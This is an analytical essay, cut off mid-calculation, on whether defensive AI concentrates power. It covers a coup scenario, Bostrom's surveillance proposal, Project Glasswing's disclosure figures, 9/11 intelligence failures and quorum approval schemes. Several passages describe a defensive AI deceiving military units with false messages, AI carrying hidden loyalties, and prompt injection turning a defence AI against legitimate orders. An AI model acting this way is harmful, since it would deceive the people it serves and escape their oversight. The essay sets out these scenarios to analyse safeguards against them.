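All three routes depend on AI far more capable than the models of early 2025. AI has since moved closer to that level in hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

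### From network defence to political control

Suppose a president buys an AI to protect ministries, phone companies and power stations from hackers, and the police later connect it to street cameras to keep public order. The table adapts one of Forethought's scenarios, in which an elected leader removes the checks on the presidency.

| Step | What the defensive AI contributes | How speculative it is |
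|---|---|---|
| Watch opponents | Searches of messages, movements and contacts | Least: FBI staff searched for 19,000 donors to a campaign without advanced AI |
| Punish them selectively | Matching of government records to find minor offences | Partly: agencies already merge records, but prosecutors and judges would have to cooperate |
| Disrupt them | Locked accounts and disconnected newsrooms, explained as a response to malware | Partly: the Stryker attack proved that one console can disable tens of thousands of devices, but the political use is hypothetical |
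| Create an emergency | A cyberattack on infrastructure that the president blames on a foreign power | Highly: investigators would have to believe it |
| Enforce the new order | Control of armed machines that replace soldiers and police | Most: this needs autonomous forces on a large scale |

The first three steps would do serious harm even if the president went no further, because an opposition that cannot organise will struggle to win elections. The last step is the hardest for a network defender, which cannot arrest anyone. If the soldiers refuse, as some did in South Korea, the plan may fail. But a defender that controls military communications could make refusal less likely by sending every unit a false message that the others have already joined. Forethought describes a similar plot, in which officers who all rely on one AI adviser receive the same false advice at once.

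If a plan had five steps, each with an even chance of success, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. The chance would be higher if early successes made later ones easier, as they would when surveillance reveals which officers will obey. Nobody has the data to estimate the real chance. The evidence gives much more reason to fear gradual erosion, using tools that exist now, than a sudden AI coup.

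### The case for watching everyone

Small groups outside government could be dangerous too. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines physicists in the 1930s discovering that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery.

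Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

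If one person in a million would use the battery bomb, a lower rate than Bostrom thinks plausible, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and the threat of prison won't deter them. Halving their number would help little, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If that number is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000, cutting 8,000 attackers to 4,000 changes the outcome in only about 8% of cases, which is close to Bostrom's own estimate of 5% or 10%.

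The remaining option is to catch people before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends suspicious ones to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. It is hard to imagine a defensive AI with broader authority. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also argues that governments might have to build such a system in advance, because they could have only days or hours of warning about a black ball.

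Such a system would have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters among eight billion people, the system could wrongly accuse at most one innocent person in 10,000 without exceeding that ratio. If it wrongly accused one in 100, it would accuse 80 million innocent people.

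Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the surveillance would be worth its dangers. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views and make everyone more guarded. He uses the term "turnkey totalitarianism" for a system that governments build in advance and leave switched off, because somebody may later switch it on. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, people might never be free to try an alternative.

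The surveillance system would itself be a single point of failure, with or without a world government. People who want to destroy civilisation would have a strong reason to get jobs there or break into it. They could also look for a blind spot in the AI that reads the recordings, which would make the AI fail everywhere. Governments might neglect other defences because this one seemed to work. Whoever controlled the system would already have the surveillance that a coup requires.

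Bostrom proposes a safeguard called "structured transparency", under which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information needed. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to this, but leaves open how likely it is in practice. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. The hurried passage of the PATRIOT Act gives that argument some support. But limits on surveillance have also gradually weakened in calmer years, so a careful start is not enough.

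Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, offers a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing. Nielsen treats the two as ends of a range and takes the vulnerable end seriously. He also points out that a recipe for disaster depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of physics. For example, a germ can cause a pandemic only if people's immune systems cannot cope with it.

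A society can therefore sometimes make itself less vulnerable without watching anyone, by developing vaccines or filtering the air in buildings. Bostrom calls the general policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones "differential technological development". Nielsen worries that markets supply too little protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others.

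### Giving defenders the strongest models first

A defensive AI that finds software flaws to repair can also find them for attack. Differential access is the policy of giving defenders a capability before attackers can get it. Developers can offer weak capabilities to everyone, stronger ones to vetted users and the most dangerous ones to very few, but whoever chooses the recipients gains power over everyone else's security.

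Project Glasswing is the most prominent example. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted defenders to prepare before then.

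The choice of partners makes sense, because a flaw in Microsoft's or CrowdStrike's software could expose millions of machines. It also strengthens companies that already have deep access to other people's computers. Anthropic sets the conditions for joining, although it suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the right one to run such work.

A head start is useful only if defenders repair the flaws they find. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. These are the figures for 2 November:

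| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 had no outside review |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure" and counts only 217 repairs, the number of findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. The 629 is a better measure of repairs because, as Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026), it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered Anthropic. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft quietly repair in their own products.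 Outsiders cannot judge that part of the project, which may be the most important.

The share of reported vulnerabilities that have been repaired is rising, but slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 repairs from 1,596 reports on 22 May, or 6%. By November the share had doubled to 12%, after maintainers made 532 more repairs in 164 days. At that pace, the other 4,458 reports would take nearly four years. Some of those reports are mistaken or duplicates and need no repair, but the wait is still far longer than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected rivals to take to catch up.

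Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company has too few people to check what its models find. Sending unchecked reports moves that work to the software's maintainers. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still waiting. This is consistent with outside firms confirming 94% of the findings they reviewed, because that rate doesn't cover findings they never reviewed.

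VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and interprets this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

The backlog of unreported flaws also concentrates power. Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they have not yet had the capacity to report. A list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software would be extremely valuable to an intelligence agency or a criminal, and this one grows with each month of delay.

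### Keeping models inside the company

A developer can also withhold its best model from everyone outside the company. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies were already using new models internally for months before releasing them, and that safety and security concerns could lengthen the delay. Anthropic partly withheld Mythos Preview, which it shared with its Glasswing partners but did not plan to release generally.

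Keeping a model internal makes it harder for criminals to obtain, but also creates the exclusive access that worries Forethought. Executives could use the model while customers, rivals and legislators had nothing comparable. The executives might also conceal its capabilities, since in 2025 no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

Governments can get early access as well. According to Forethought, a recent executive order gives at least some parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That helps officials test a model and protect their own networks. It also gives the executive branch a lead over the legislators and judges who are supposed to restrain it, unless they get access at the same time.

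### Rules, suppliers and audits

Forethought's remedies are meant to restore some of the resistance that soldiers and officials provide today. Its 2025 report recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI cannot spread through the whole force. This protects well against a corrupt supplier but poorly against a president who lawfully commands every supplier's product. Even with several suppliers, an army can end up relying mostly on one, as in the plot with the AI adviser, where most officers prefer the best one.

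The 2026 proposals include "law-following AI", which would refuse illegal orders. It might do so more reliably than a frightened junior officer. It would help most with plainly illegal orders, such as shutting down a newspaper, and least after a leader has changed the law or declared an emergency. Forethought lists as open questions which laws the AI should follow and how it should judge doubtful cases. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make a network-defense AI treat a legitimate order to block an attack as illegal.

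Rules also need to be hard to withdraw. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. Forethought wants Congress to write limits into the annual defence and intelligence bills, which it has to pass anyway. The limits could cap how much autonomous force one person may command or require several people to authorise its use.

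Someone outside the chain of command must be able to check whether officials follow the rules. Suppliers often can't, because government contracts may forbid them to retain data. Forethought therefore proposes complete logs of government AI use, automatic alerts to a court or congressional committee, and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office to audit AI in national security. AI could be easier to supervise than officials in one respect, because it can record each step of its work. But the logs only help if someone independent reads them, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board currently has too few members to vote. Forethought also wants legislators and judges to use AI themselves, because they couldn't otherwise keep up with an automated government.

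Detecting hidden loyalties requires a different kind of audit, in which auditors would need access to the training data, the code and the model's internal workings. Researchers also still have to develop better detection methods. The company's security department would have to stop senior executives from tampering with a model, which few such departments have the authority to do.

Forethought concedes that a determined leader could dismantle many of these protections. But it argues that some, such as the terms of a supplier's contract, cannot be removed without another party's consent, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. A leader who spends months removing safeguards also gives opponents time to notice.

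### Does sharing capability arm attackers?

Forethought's advice to share strong AI with more people seems to conflict with keeping it from criminals. Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking the model or misusing it. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 5%. With 200 it is 18%, and with 100,000 a failure is nearly certain. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In June it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for general release.

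This is a good reason not to give everyone a model that can break into power stations, but a much weaker reason to leave control with one company or one president. Where public release is too dangerous, Forethought suggests sharing capabilities with auditors, oversight bodies, the legislature and more of a developer's own staff. Some of these groups only need to supervise the model. For example, a judge can read a record of which accounts an AI locked, and why, without learning how to attack anything.

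Many defenders don't need the model either. A vetted company could test a hospital's network and send the hospital the results, or a software maker could send it a patch. A published patch protects the president's opponents as well as the president's ministries, and it gives nobody control over their computers. But attackers can study the patch to learn what the flaw was, then look for hospitals that haven't installed it.

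## Do failures to connect intelligence show that defence must be integrated?

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Several government agencies already had information about some of the hijackers, but nobody had put it together. Supporters of integrated defence often cite this failure because it suggests that separate defenders can each hold part of a warning that none of them recognises. The 9/11 Commission, an independent panel, investigated what went wrong, and its 2004 report led to the largest reorganisation of American intelligence since the 1940s.

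### What the agencies knew about two hijackers

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to a "Khalid" and a "Nawaf" who seemed to be planning something. According to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, the NSA's own database contained enough information to work out Nawaf's full name. With that name, the State Department could have found that he had a US visa. But the NSA waited for other agencies to request this research, and none did.

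In January 2000 the CIA, which gathers intelligence abroad, tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia and also learned that he had a US visa. It lost track of him and Hazmi in Bangkok, and on 15 January both men flew to Los Angeles. In March the CIA received a cable reporting Hazmi's flight, but it did not get either man onto the State Department's watchlist until August 2001.

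The FBI, which would have had to find the men inside the United States, nearly heard about them much earlier. An FBI officer on loan to the CIA drafted a message to the FBI about their travel on 5 January 2000, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005). Nobody sent it, apparently because it needed editing or was in the wrong format. Between 50 and 60 people, including officers on loan from the FBI and NSA, read at least one of six cables about the men's travel. The CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report* accuses the inspector general of using cables and emails selectively.

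FBI staff at the CIA could read the CIA's internal cables, but they had no clear duty to do so. *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a chapter of the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004), reports that the senior FBI officer in the CIA's bin Laden unit tried to read all the unit's incoming cables but found there were too many. He left in January 2000, his post stayed empty until July, and his successor did not think his job included reading them all. Meanwhile, the two hijackers, Mihdhar and Hazmi, had moved to San Diego, where they lodged with a long-time FBI informant.

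The agencies had another chance to share what they knew on 11 June 2001, when analysts from both met FBI agents in New York investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of an American warship, the USS Cole. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* recounts that the analysts showed the agents photographs from the Malaysian meeting. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight but believed he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

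In August an FBI analyst working at the CIA, who was rereading the old cables in her free time, realised that both men had entered the country. On 28 August the FBI asked its New York office to search for Mihdhar. The request was marked "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. The office assigned the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

### The wall, the memo and the flight student

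An experienced agent from the Cole investigation asked to join the search for Mihdhar. An FBI analyst told him he couldn't, because he worked on criminal cases and this was an intelligence case. He replied in an angry email that "someday someone will die" because of such rules.

The rules had the reasonable purpose of stopping prosecutors from using the secret surveillance court to avoid the requirements for an ordinary warrant. Its judges could approve searches on weaker evidence of crime, so other courts insisted that the "primary purpose" must be foreign intelligence. In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures for passing intelligence to prosecutors. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* explains how officials applied these procedures too broadly, creating what became known as "the wall". A senior FBI official warned agents that sharing too much could end their careers,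 and many came to believe that they could not share any intelligence with criminal investigators. In fact the NSA had approved passing on its information about Mihdhar, and the Cole agent could legally have looked for him.

The wall divided authority to prevent misuse, but frightened staff made it much stricter than its designers intended. Dividing control of a defensive AI will probably have the same result if officials risk punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

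Other warnings stalled inside the FBI. On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended contacting the schools and checking the students' visas. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought that acting on it would not have uncovered the plot, but might have made the FBI take its next warning more seriously.

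That warning came in August, when agents in Minneapolis investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but officials at FBI headquarters thought there was too little evidence linking him to a foreign power to ask the secret court for a warrant. When headquarters complained that the Minneapolis agents were trying to alarm people, their supervisor answered that he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center.

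The CIA's director heard about Moussaoui on 23 August. The FBI's acting director did not hear until 11 September, so the news passed between agencies faster than it moved up through the FBI. A terrorist already cooperating with American investigators recognised Moussaoui from al-Qaeda's training camps, but they learned this only after the attacks.

### What the Commission concluded

One analyst with access to the NSA's intercepts, the CIA's cables and the visa records could have put Mihdhar and Hazmi on a watchlist 20 months before the September 11 attacks. This is the best historical evidence for integration, and the case seems even stronger for an AI that could read every cable without being asked.

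The 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting the two hijackers would have been enough to stop the attacks. Neither was a pilot, and al-Qaeda had replaced other members who could not enter the country. Arresting them in late August might have done more, because al-Qaeda would have had less time to adapt. The CIA's inspector general also found no single failure that explained the attacks.

The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* argued that agencies failed to "connect the dots" because nobody was in charge of a case from beginning to end, with the power to get information from any agency and assign tasks. It recommended a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to combine intelligence and plan joint operations, and a national intelligence director to oversee all the agencies. Congress created both in December 2004. The PATRIOT Act had already lowered the wall between intelligence and criminal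 investigations by requiring only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of a search.

Under the 9/11 Commission's proposal, the National Counterterrorism Center would plan operations, but the FBI, the CIA and other agencies would carry them out. Even with this division, the Commission warned that its proposal "may concentrate too much power in one place" and wanted the law to define the limits.

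### The Christmas bomber

The new arrangement failed a serious test on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. His bomb caught fire without exploding, and the crew restrained him. Five weeks earlier, his father had told American embassy officials in Nigeria that extremists might be influencing his son, who planned to go to Yemen. The agencies also had reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning attacks, and fragments of information about a man later identified as Abdulmutallab.

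The White House (2010) concluded that analysts at the CIA and the NCTC had access to all this information before the attack. It found that they had failed to connect the reports and that no agency had taken responsibility for following up the threat. Poor sharing did not appear to have contributed to the failure, and the White House concluded that the agencies did not need another reorganisation. ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010) reports that Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had led the 9/11 Commission, also blamed poor analysis rather than poor sharing.

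The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 failures, most of them failures to search, analyse or act. For example, the State Department overlooked Abdulmutallab's visa, partly because someone had misspelled his name. The NCTC's watchlisting office processed the information it received but did not look for more.

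At least three of the 14 do concern sharing, so the White House's claim was too strong. The CIA failed to send some reports to all of its own offices and didn't distribute a key report to other agencies until after the attack. A misconfigured computer profile stopped an FBI analyst from seeing reports in the FBI's own systems. Two members of the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, wrote that some of the failures from before 2001 had persisted. Analysts still had to search several databases separately, and the NCTC denied that any one agency had sole responsibility for connecting reports. The senators wanted one agency to have final responsibility while others continued to check its work.

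The CIA and NCTC were meant to provide two chances to spot the same plot. But analysts at both were focused on attacks inside Yemen, so both missed a threat to the United States. This was a correlated failure, similar to two AI monitors having the same blind spot. Sharing more data would not have changed the analysts' priorities.

### Signals, noise and hindsight

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied a similar problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before Japan's attack in 1941, American officials had many signals (evidence that pointed to the attack) but also a great deal of noise (evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere). Wohlstetter argued that they failed to foresee the attack mainly because they could not tell the two apart. Collecting more information can therefore make a warning harder to find if it adds more noise than signal.

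Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator in 2001, told the 9/11 Commission that there had been tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands. A theory about suicide hijackings would have been one of many.

Knowing what happened makes the right warning look more obvious than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by asking people to read about a little-known nineteenth-century war and estimate the chances of several outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and they rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Investigators of an intelligence failure are in a similar position because they start from the hijackers' names and work backwards.

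Hindsight bias is a strong reason to doubt that the Phoenix memo was a clear warning. Its author was worried about bombs on planes, and the memo named no plot. The bias explains much less about the search for Mihdhar or the Moussaoui case, because in both cases people recognised the danger before the attacks and tried to get others to act.

In a 2004 review for the *New York Times*, and later in the book *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, used the problem of noise to argue against the Commission's plan to centralise intelligence. He argued that the Commission's history of the attacks did not support the plan. He thought agencies had failed to combine their information because there was so much of it, because they had good reasons to protect secrets, and because they hoarded information as a source of power. A central director would not remove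 those causes, he argued, and centralisation could also delay reports to the president, reduce competition between analysts and leave fewer threats under serious consideration.

The 2009 case gives Posner some support, since the new centre shared the CIA's blind spot. But competition between agencies did not help in 2001 either, when the CIA and FBI each followed part of the same case and nobody was responsible for the whole. A single case manager could have fixed that without deciding what every analyst should think. The agencies had also worked together well without a merger in December 1999, when fear of millennium attacks led them to share information widely, though only for a few weeks.

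### Looking for 300 people among 300 million

The value of linked data also depends on whether investigators already have a suspect. Suppose an AI searches the records of all 300 million people in a country for 300 terrorist plotters, and it flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of innocent people. It would flag 297 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 flagged people would be a plotter.

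This happens because the base rate, the share of plotters in the population, is so low. If one agent needed a week to check each person, checking the list would take about 6,500 working years. That would occupy roughly half of the FBI's about 13,000 agents for a year, and by then many of the plotters would have acted.

For one in ten flagged people to be a plotter, the system could flag only about 2,700 innocent people. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 110,000 without the system missing more plotters. Linked data could achieve this if it added clues that were common among plotters but rare among the innocent people already flagged. The table shows the effect if each extra clue applies to 90% of the remaining plotters and 1% of the innocent people still on the list.

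| Evidence required | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First test only | 297 | 300,000 |
| One extra clue | 267 | 3,000 |
| Two extra clues | 241 | 30 |

These are excellent results, but real clues tend to overlap. Suppose the first test flags people who phone Yemen, and the second clue is travel to Yemen. Many innocent people with relatives there would match both. If the second clue applied to 20% of the innocent people on the list, 60,000 of them would remain.

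If each linked database became a separate reason for suspicion, false alarms would add up as they do with independent monitors. Ten databases with the same 0.1% error rate could together flag about 3 million innocent people.

The search for Mihdhar was much easier because investigators had his name, his visa and evidence of his contacts. If one in ten people with such evidence against them is a plotter, about 99% of the people the original test flagged would be plotters. The 2001 failures are therefore good evidence for linking records about known suspects, but poor evidence for searching everyone's records to find unknown ones.

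### What wide sharing costs

Sharing also lets one untrustworthy person take much more. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. The State Department had made the cables available on a military network as part of the effort after 2001 to share more information. After the leak, it cut off that access.

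Edward Snowden had administrator privileges on NSA systems, and the House intelligence committee later estimated that he took 1.5 million documents. Part of the leak benefited the public by exposing the bulk collection of phone records. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer networks for the Air National Guard in Massachusetts, posted secret documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, including some about the war in Ukraine. His job gave him little reason to read them. Supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

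Suppose ten agencies each have 10,000 employees and a million secret files. If they merge their files and let everyone read them, the number of possible leakers stays the same, but each can now take ten million files. The expected loss is ten times as large, even if nobody becomes less trustworthy. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were relatively easy to discover because their documents became public, but a foreign spy with the same access would try to keep the theft secret.

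An AI that reads every agency's files would have at least as much access as these employees, and so would an attacker who took control of it. The AI could detect unusual downloads, but somebody outside its control would have to monitor what it read.

### Merging, pointing and warning

"Better information sharing" can mean three things. Agencies can merge their databases so that analysts search one collection. They can keep their records separate and share an index that lets an analyst see that another agency has something on a person, but not what it is. Or they can accept a duty to warn, under which whoever learns of a danger must inform the people able to stop it.

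The 9/11 Commission recommended something close to pointers. Agencies would keep their own databases but let other agencies search them. Analysts would first see a version of each report without its secret sources, and could then ask for more. They would get it if the network's rules allowed, and a log would record who had looked.

| Missed chance | Merged database | Pointers | Duty to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
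| Identifying Hazmi, January 2000 | Helps if somebody searches | Helps if somebody searches | Little help, because the NSA had not identified him |
| Mihdhar's visa, from January 2000 | Helps the FBI if it searches his name | Helps the FBI if it searches his name | Helps most, because the CIA already knew |
| Phoenix memo, July 2001 | Little help | Little help | Helps only if a named manager must answer |
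| Abdulmutallab, 2009 | Little help without better software | Little help, because some reports only partly identified him | Helps if one office must follow up |

In the first two cases, pointers would have worked nearly as well as a merger and left much less for a leaker to steal. Other agencies still learn from a search whom an analyst is interested in, though cryptographic matching can hide part of this.

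The best remaining argument for merging comes from the Abdulmutallab case. An index finds records that share a name or number, but the fragments about him included neither his full name nor an obvious link to his father's warning. An AI that could read all the reports together might have made the connection. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended developing systems of this kind. Such systems would need the reports on suspected terrorists, which the NCTC could already see, but not the phone records or medical files of everyone else.

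A duty to warn needs the least access to other agencies' data, but it can produce too many doubtful or vague warnings. After 2001, officials passed on practically every threat they heard of, however doubtful, even to the president. The warnings of summer 2001 were often too vague to act on, and the FBI advised other agencies to "exercise extreme vigilance" without saying what they should do. At a briefing on 5 July, an immigration official asked for a summary to send to her field offices and never received one. A useful warning would have given those offices Mihdhar's name and an instruction to stop him at the border, and required an answer within a day or two instead of 30 days.

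## Can dangerous defensive actions be made to need several approvals?

Some defensive actions are too dangerous to leave to one person or one AI. Quorum approval requires at least *k* out of *n* authorised parties to consent to an action, or *k*-of-*n* for short. It extends the two-key rule that Saltzer and Schroeder described. One system can still watch the whole network, but no single party can order its most destructive actions.

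### Two officers, two keys

The strictest rules of this kind protect nuclear weapons. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Each of the two people has to know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, which guards against mistakes as well as sabotage.

*Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives the example of the Titan II missile, which launched only if two keys were turned at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach. AMU Edge, a website of the American Military University, describes locks 12 feet apart and a further requirement that another launch centre or an airborne command centre agree. The distance stops an officer from launching alone, and the outside agreement also helps if two officers conspire or one threatens the other with a gun.

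A permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, protects against people who have the weapon but no authority to use it. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, when allied pilots in Europe sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs and a single American sentry might be the only safeguard. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the locks require two different codes, entered at almost the same time. Some later locks disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

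AMU Edge also repeats a well-known story that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, set its lock codes to eight zeros. The Air Force denies it. If the story is true, the officers the lock was meant to restrain had made it useless, and outsiders could not have seen the difference.

None of these measures restrains the person at the top. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that the two-person rule is common throughout the chain of command, yet several nuclear-armed countries give one political leader the legal authority to order an attack. The officers who receive the order check that it is genuine but have no duty to judge whether it is wise. The rule therefore protects well against capture and rogue subordinates but poorly against misuse by the rightful controller. A hospital director who appoints every approver and can dismiss them would be just as hard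 to restrain.

### Splitting a key

Computers can enforce a quorum with cryptography. Many systems carry out any order that has a valid digital signature, and producing one requires a secret key, which is in effect a very long number. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split such a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it.

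A 2-of-3 example needs only a straight line and arithmetic modulo 11, in which every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11, so that 14 becomes 3. Let the secret be 5. The person who splits it picks another number at random, say 3, and uses the line 5 + 3*x*:

- The first holder gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 8.
- The second gets the value at *x* = 2, which is 11, or 0.
- The third gets the value at *x* = 3, which is 14, or 3.

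The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0, and any two holders can work it out. The first and second shares are 8 and 0, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so one step back from 8 gives 5. The second and third shares are 0 and 3, a change of 3, so two steps back from 0 give −6, which also equals 5. The first and third shares are 8 and 3, a change of −5, or 6, over two steps. That is 3 per step, so one step back from 8 again gives 5.

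A holder who has only the 8 learns nothing about the secret, because a line through that point could give any of the 11 possible secrets, all equally likely. Real systems use far larger numbers. A quorum of three uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

With Shamir's method, the holders must rebuild the key to use it, and anyone who controls the computer where they do so can copy the key and use it without them from then on. A threshold signature avoids this because each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without the key ever existing in one place.

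The same numbers give a rough idea of how this works. If signing message number 4 means multiplying it by the secret, 5, the right signature is 20, which is 9 modulo 11. The secret equals twice the first share minus the second, so the first holder sends 2 × 8 × 4 = 64, which is also 9 modulo 11, and the second sends 0 × 4 = 0. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the right signature, 9, without anyone rebuilding the secret. Anyone could reverse this multiplication and work out the shares, so real schemes use operations that nobody knows a practical way to reverse.

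### The internet's root key

The most public quorum protects the domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into network addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that the addresses are genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two US sites. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites to use the key, following a published script while the meeting is streamed live on video.

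Each site has seven volunteers who control access to the smart cards that activate the device, and at least three of them must take part. The device then signs internally, so the root key does not leave it. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that unlocks an encrypted backup, and five of them would be needed to restore the backup after a disaster.

This process is slow, but ICANN can wait because each ceremony produces signatures for months ahead. In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed a ceremony by several days, and internet users noticed nothing. That April, when the pandemic stopped people from travelling, ICANN temporarily and publicly gave up some of the separation of control by having volunteers send their keys to its staff, who prepared nine months of signatures in one session.

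### A second administrator for remote wipes

Ordinary companies can buy a simpler version. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the check that CISA recommended after intruders wiped Stryker's devices. Once a company turns it on for wipes, Intune holds each wipe request until a different administrator approves it, and the requester must then complete it. Even a Global Administrator cannot approve their own request. Requests expire after three days without further action. The company can apply the same check to scripts, apps, administrators' roles and the approval policies themselves. If changes to those policies didn't need approval, an intruder could turn the check off first.

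Intune's approval check has practical gaps. It does not notify approvers of a new request, so in an emergency somebody has to phone them. In March 2026 an administrator complained about this on Microsoft's website and added that no policy covered the Autopilot reset, which returns a Windows computer to a fresh state and could cause as much damage as a mass wipe if done in bulk. Microsoft (2026) replied that it was investigating notifications. A company can also lock itself out if it requires approval for role changes before giving its approvers the right roles. Microsoft's remedy is to delete that requirement, fix the roles and then restore the requirement.

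A more serious problem is that approvals come from accounts, so anyone who can add accounts to the group of approvers can approve their own requests. Stryker's intruders had created an account of their own. If they could have created a second one and added it to that group, they could have approved their own wipe.

### How many approvers?

Requiring more approvals makes a wrongful action less likely and a blocked one more likely. Take approvers who are each corrupted with probability 1%, meaning that somebody has bribed, deceived or hacked them, and absent with probability 5%. A 2-of-3 rule fails to stop a wrongful action if at least two are corrupted:

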